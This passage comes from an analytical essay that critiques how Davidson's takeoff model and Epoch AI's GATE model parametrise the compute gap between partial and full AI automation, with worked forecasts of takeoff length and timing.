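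The original rule has some basis, because if tasks lie close together above the 20% mark, they may well lie close together below it. But that is a second assumption about how tasks are distributed, and a user who changes only the gap adopts it without noticing. It also fits poorly with Davidson's expectation, in the longer report, that the distance from 1% to 20% is at least about as large as the distance from 20% to 100%. The model's default makes the first distance half the second. When the critic adjusted the alternative rule to match Davidson's expectation, the forecast date for full automation moved a little over two years earlier.

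### Slow takeoffs and sudden jumps

Davidson concludes that there is no time for a very slow takeoff unless full automation is very hard to reach. This conclusion doesn't depend on a link between the requirement and the gap. In the FTM's central scenario, crossing a gap of 4 OOMs takes 5 years, and in the critic's run with the original rule, crossing 7 OOMs takes 8.6. Extrapolating from these figures suggests that a takeoff of more than ten years needs a gap of at least 8 OOMs. If partial automation needs more than 1e27 FLOP, as Davidson believes, the full requirement must then be above 1e35. This follows from the limits of AI in 2022, with no assumption about hard tasks or correlated draws.

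The FTM assumes that compute is what separates partial from full automation. The critic describes a world in which the hard tasks can't be automated until high-quality data is available, and investment slumps in the meantime. Takeoff could then last well over a decade even if full automation needs only a modest amount of compute. The FTM can't produce this result because it has no input for data, so the absence of slow takeoffs in its output isn't evidence against the critic's scenario.

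Sudden progress would also weaken the link between the gap and the length of takeoff, because it could take AI across a wide gap very quickly. Davidson gives about a 6% chance to a jump worth more than ten years of earlier progress somewhere around the human range. His final probabilities adjust the simulation's results by judgement, and these adjustments don't depend on the size of the gap. He adds about ten percentage points to the chance of a takeoff shorter than a year, mostly because such a jump is possible. He also lengthens takeoff in general by about 30%, to allow for delays in deploying AI, moving workers to other tasks and gathering data. His median stays at 3 years, but the 90th percentile rises from 12.5 years to 20.

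### GATE's fixed share

In the FTM, the user enters the gap in OOMs, while in GATE, Epoch AI's later model, the user enters it as a share of the distance from the largest run to the full requirement. Both models then derive the compute at which large-scale automation begins. Raising only the full requirement by one OOM leaves the gap unchanged in the FTM and widens it by about 0.5 OOMs in GATE.

The difference is large enough to change a forecast. If a forecaster lowers GATE's full requirement from its default of 1e36.5 to 1e33 and keeps the share at its default of 55%, the start of the gap falls from about 1e30.6 to 1e29.0. If the gap instead stays fixed at its original 5.9 OOMs, as it would in the FTM, the start falls to about 1e27.1. If the largest run grows by half an OOM a year from 5e25 at the start of 2025, it reaches 1e29.0 in mid-2031 and 1e27.1 in the autumn of 2027. The forecaster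 has expressed no view about easy tasks in either case, but entering the gap as a fixed number of OOMs rather than a share makes large-scale automation start almost four years earlier.

In GATE, too, earlier automation feeds back into progress. Epoch AI describes the model's core as a loop in which investment buys more computation, computation automates tasks, and automation raises output, which funds more investment. If the compute needed for full automation is held fixed, a wider gap means that partial automation needs less compute, so the loop starts sooner and full automation should arrive earlier.

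Epoch AI doesn't present GATE's output as its own forecast. It recommends the model for studying the general pattern of AI automation and calls the numbers much less reliable. The solver can also fail for some combinations of inputs, and Epoch AI advises users who get a surprising result to check whether it holds when they change the settings slightly. The same check would be useful when testing a very low compute requirement for full automation, as would a second run with the share raised enough to keep the gap at its original width. At a full requirement of 1e33, that share would be about 81%.
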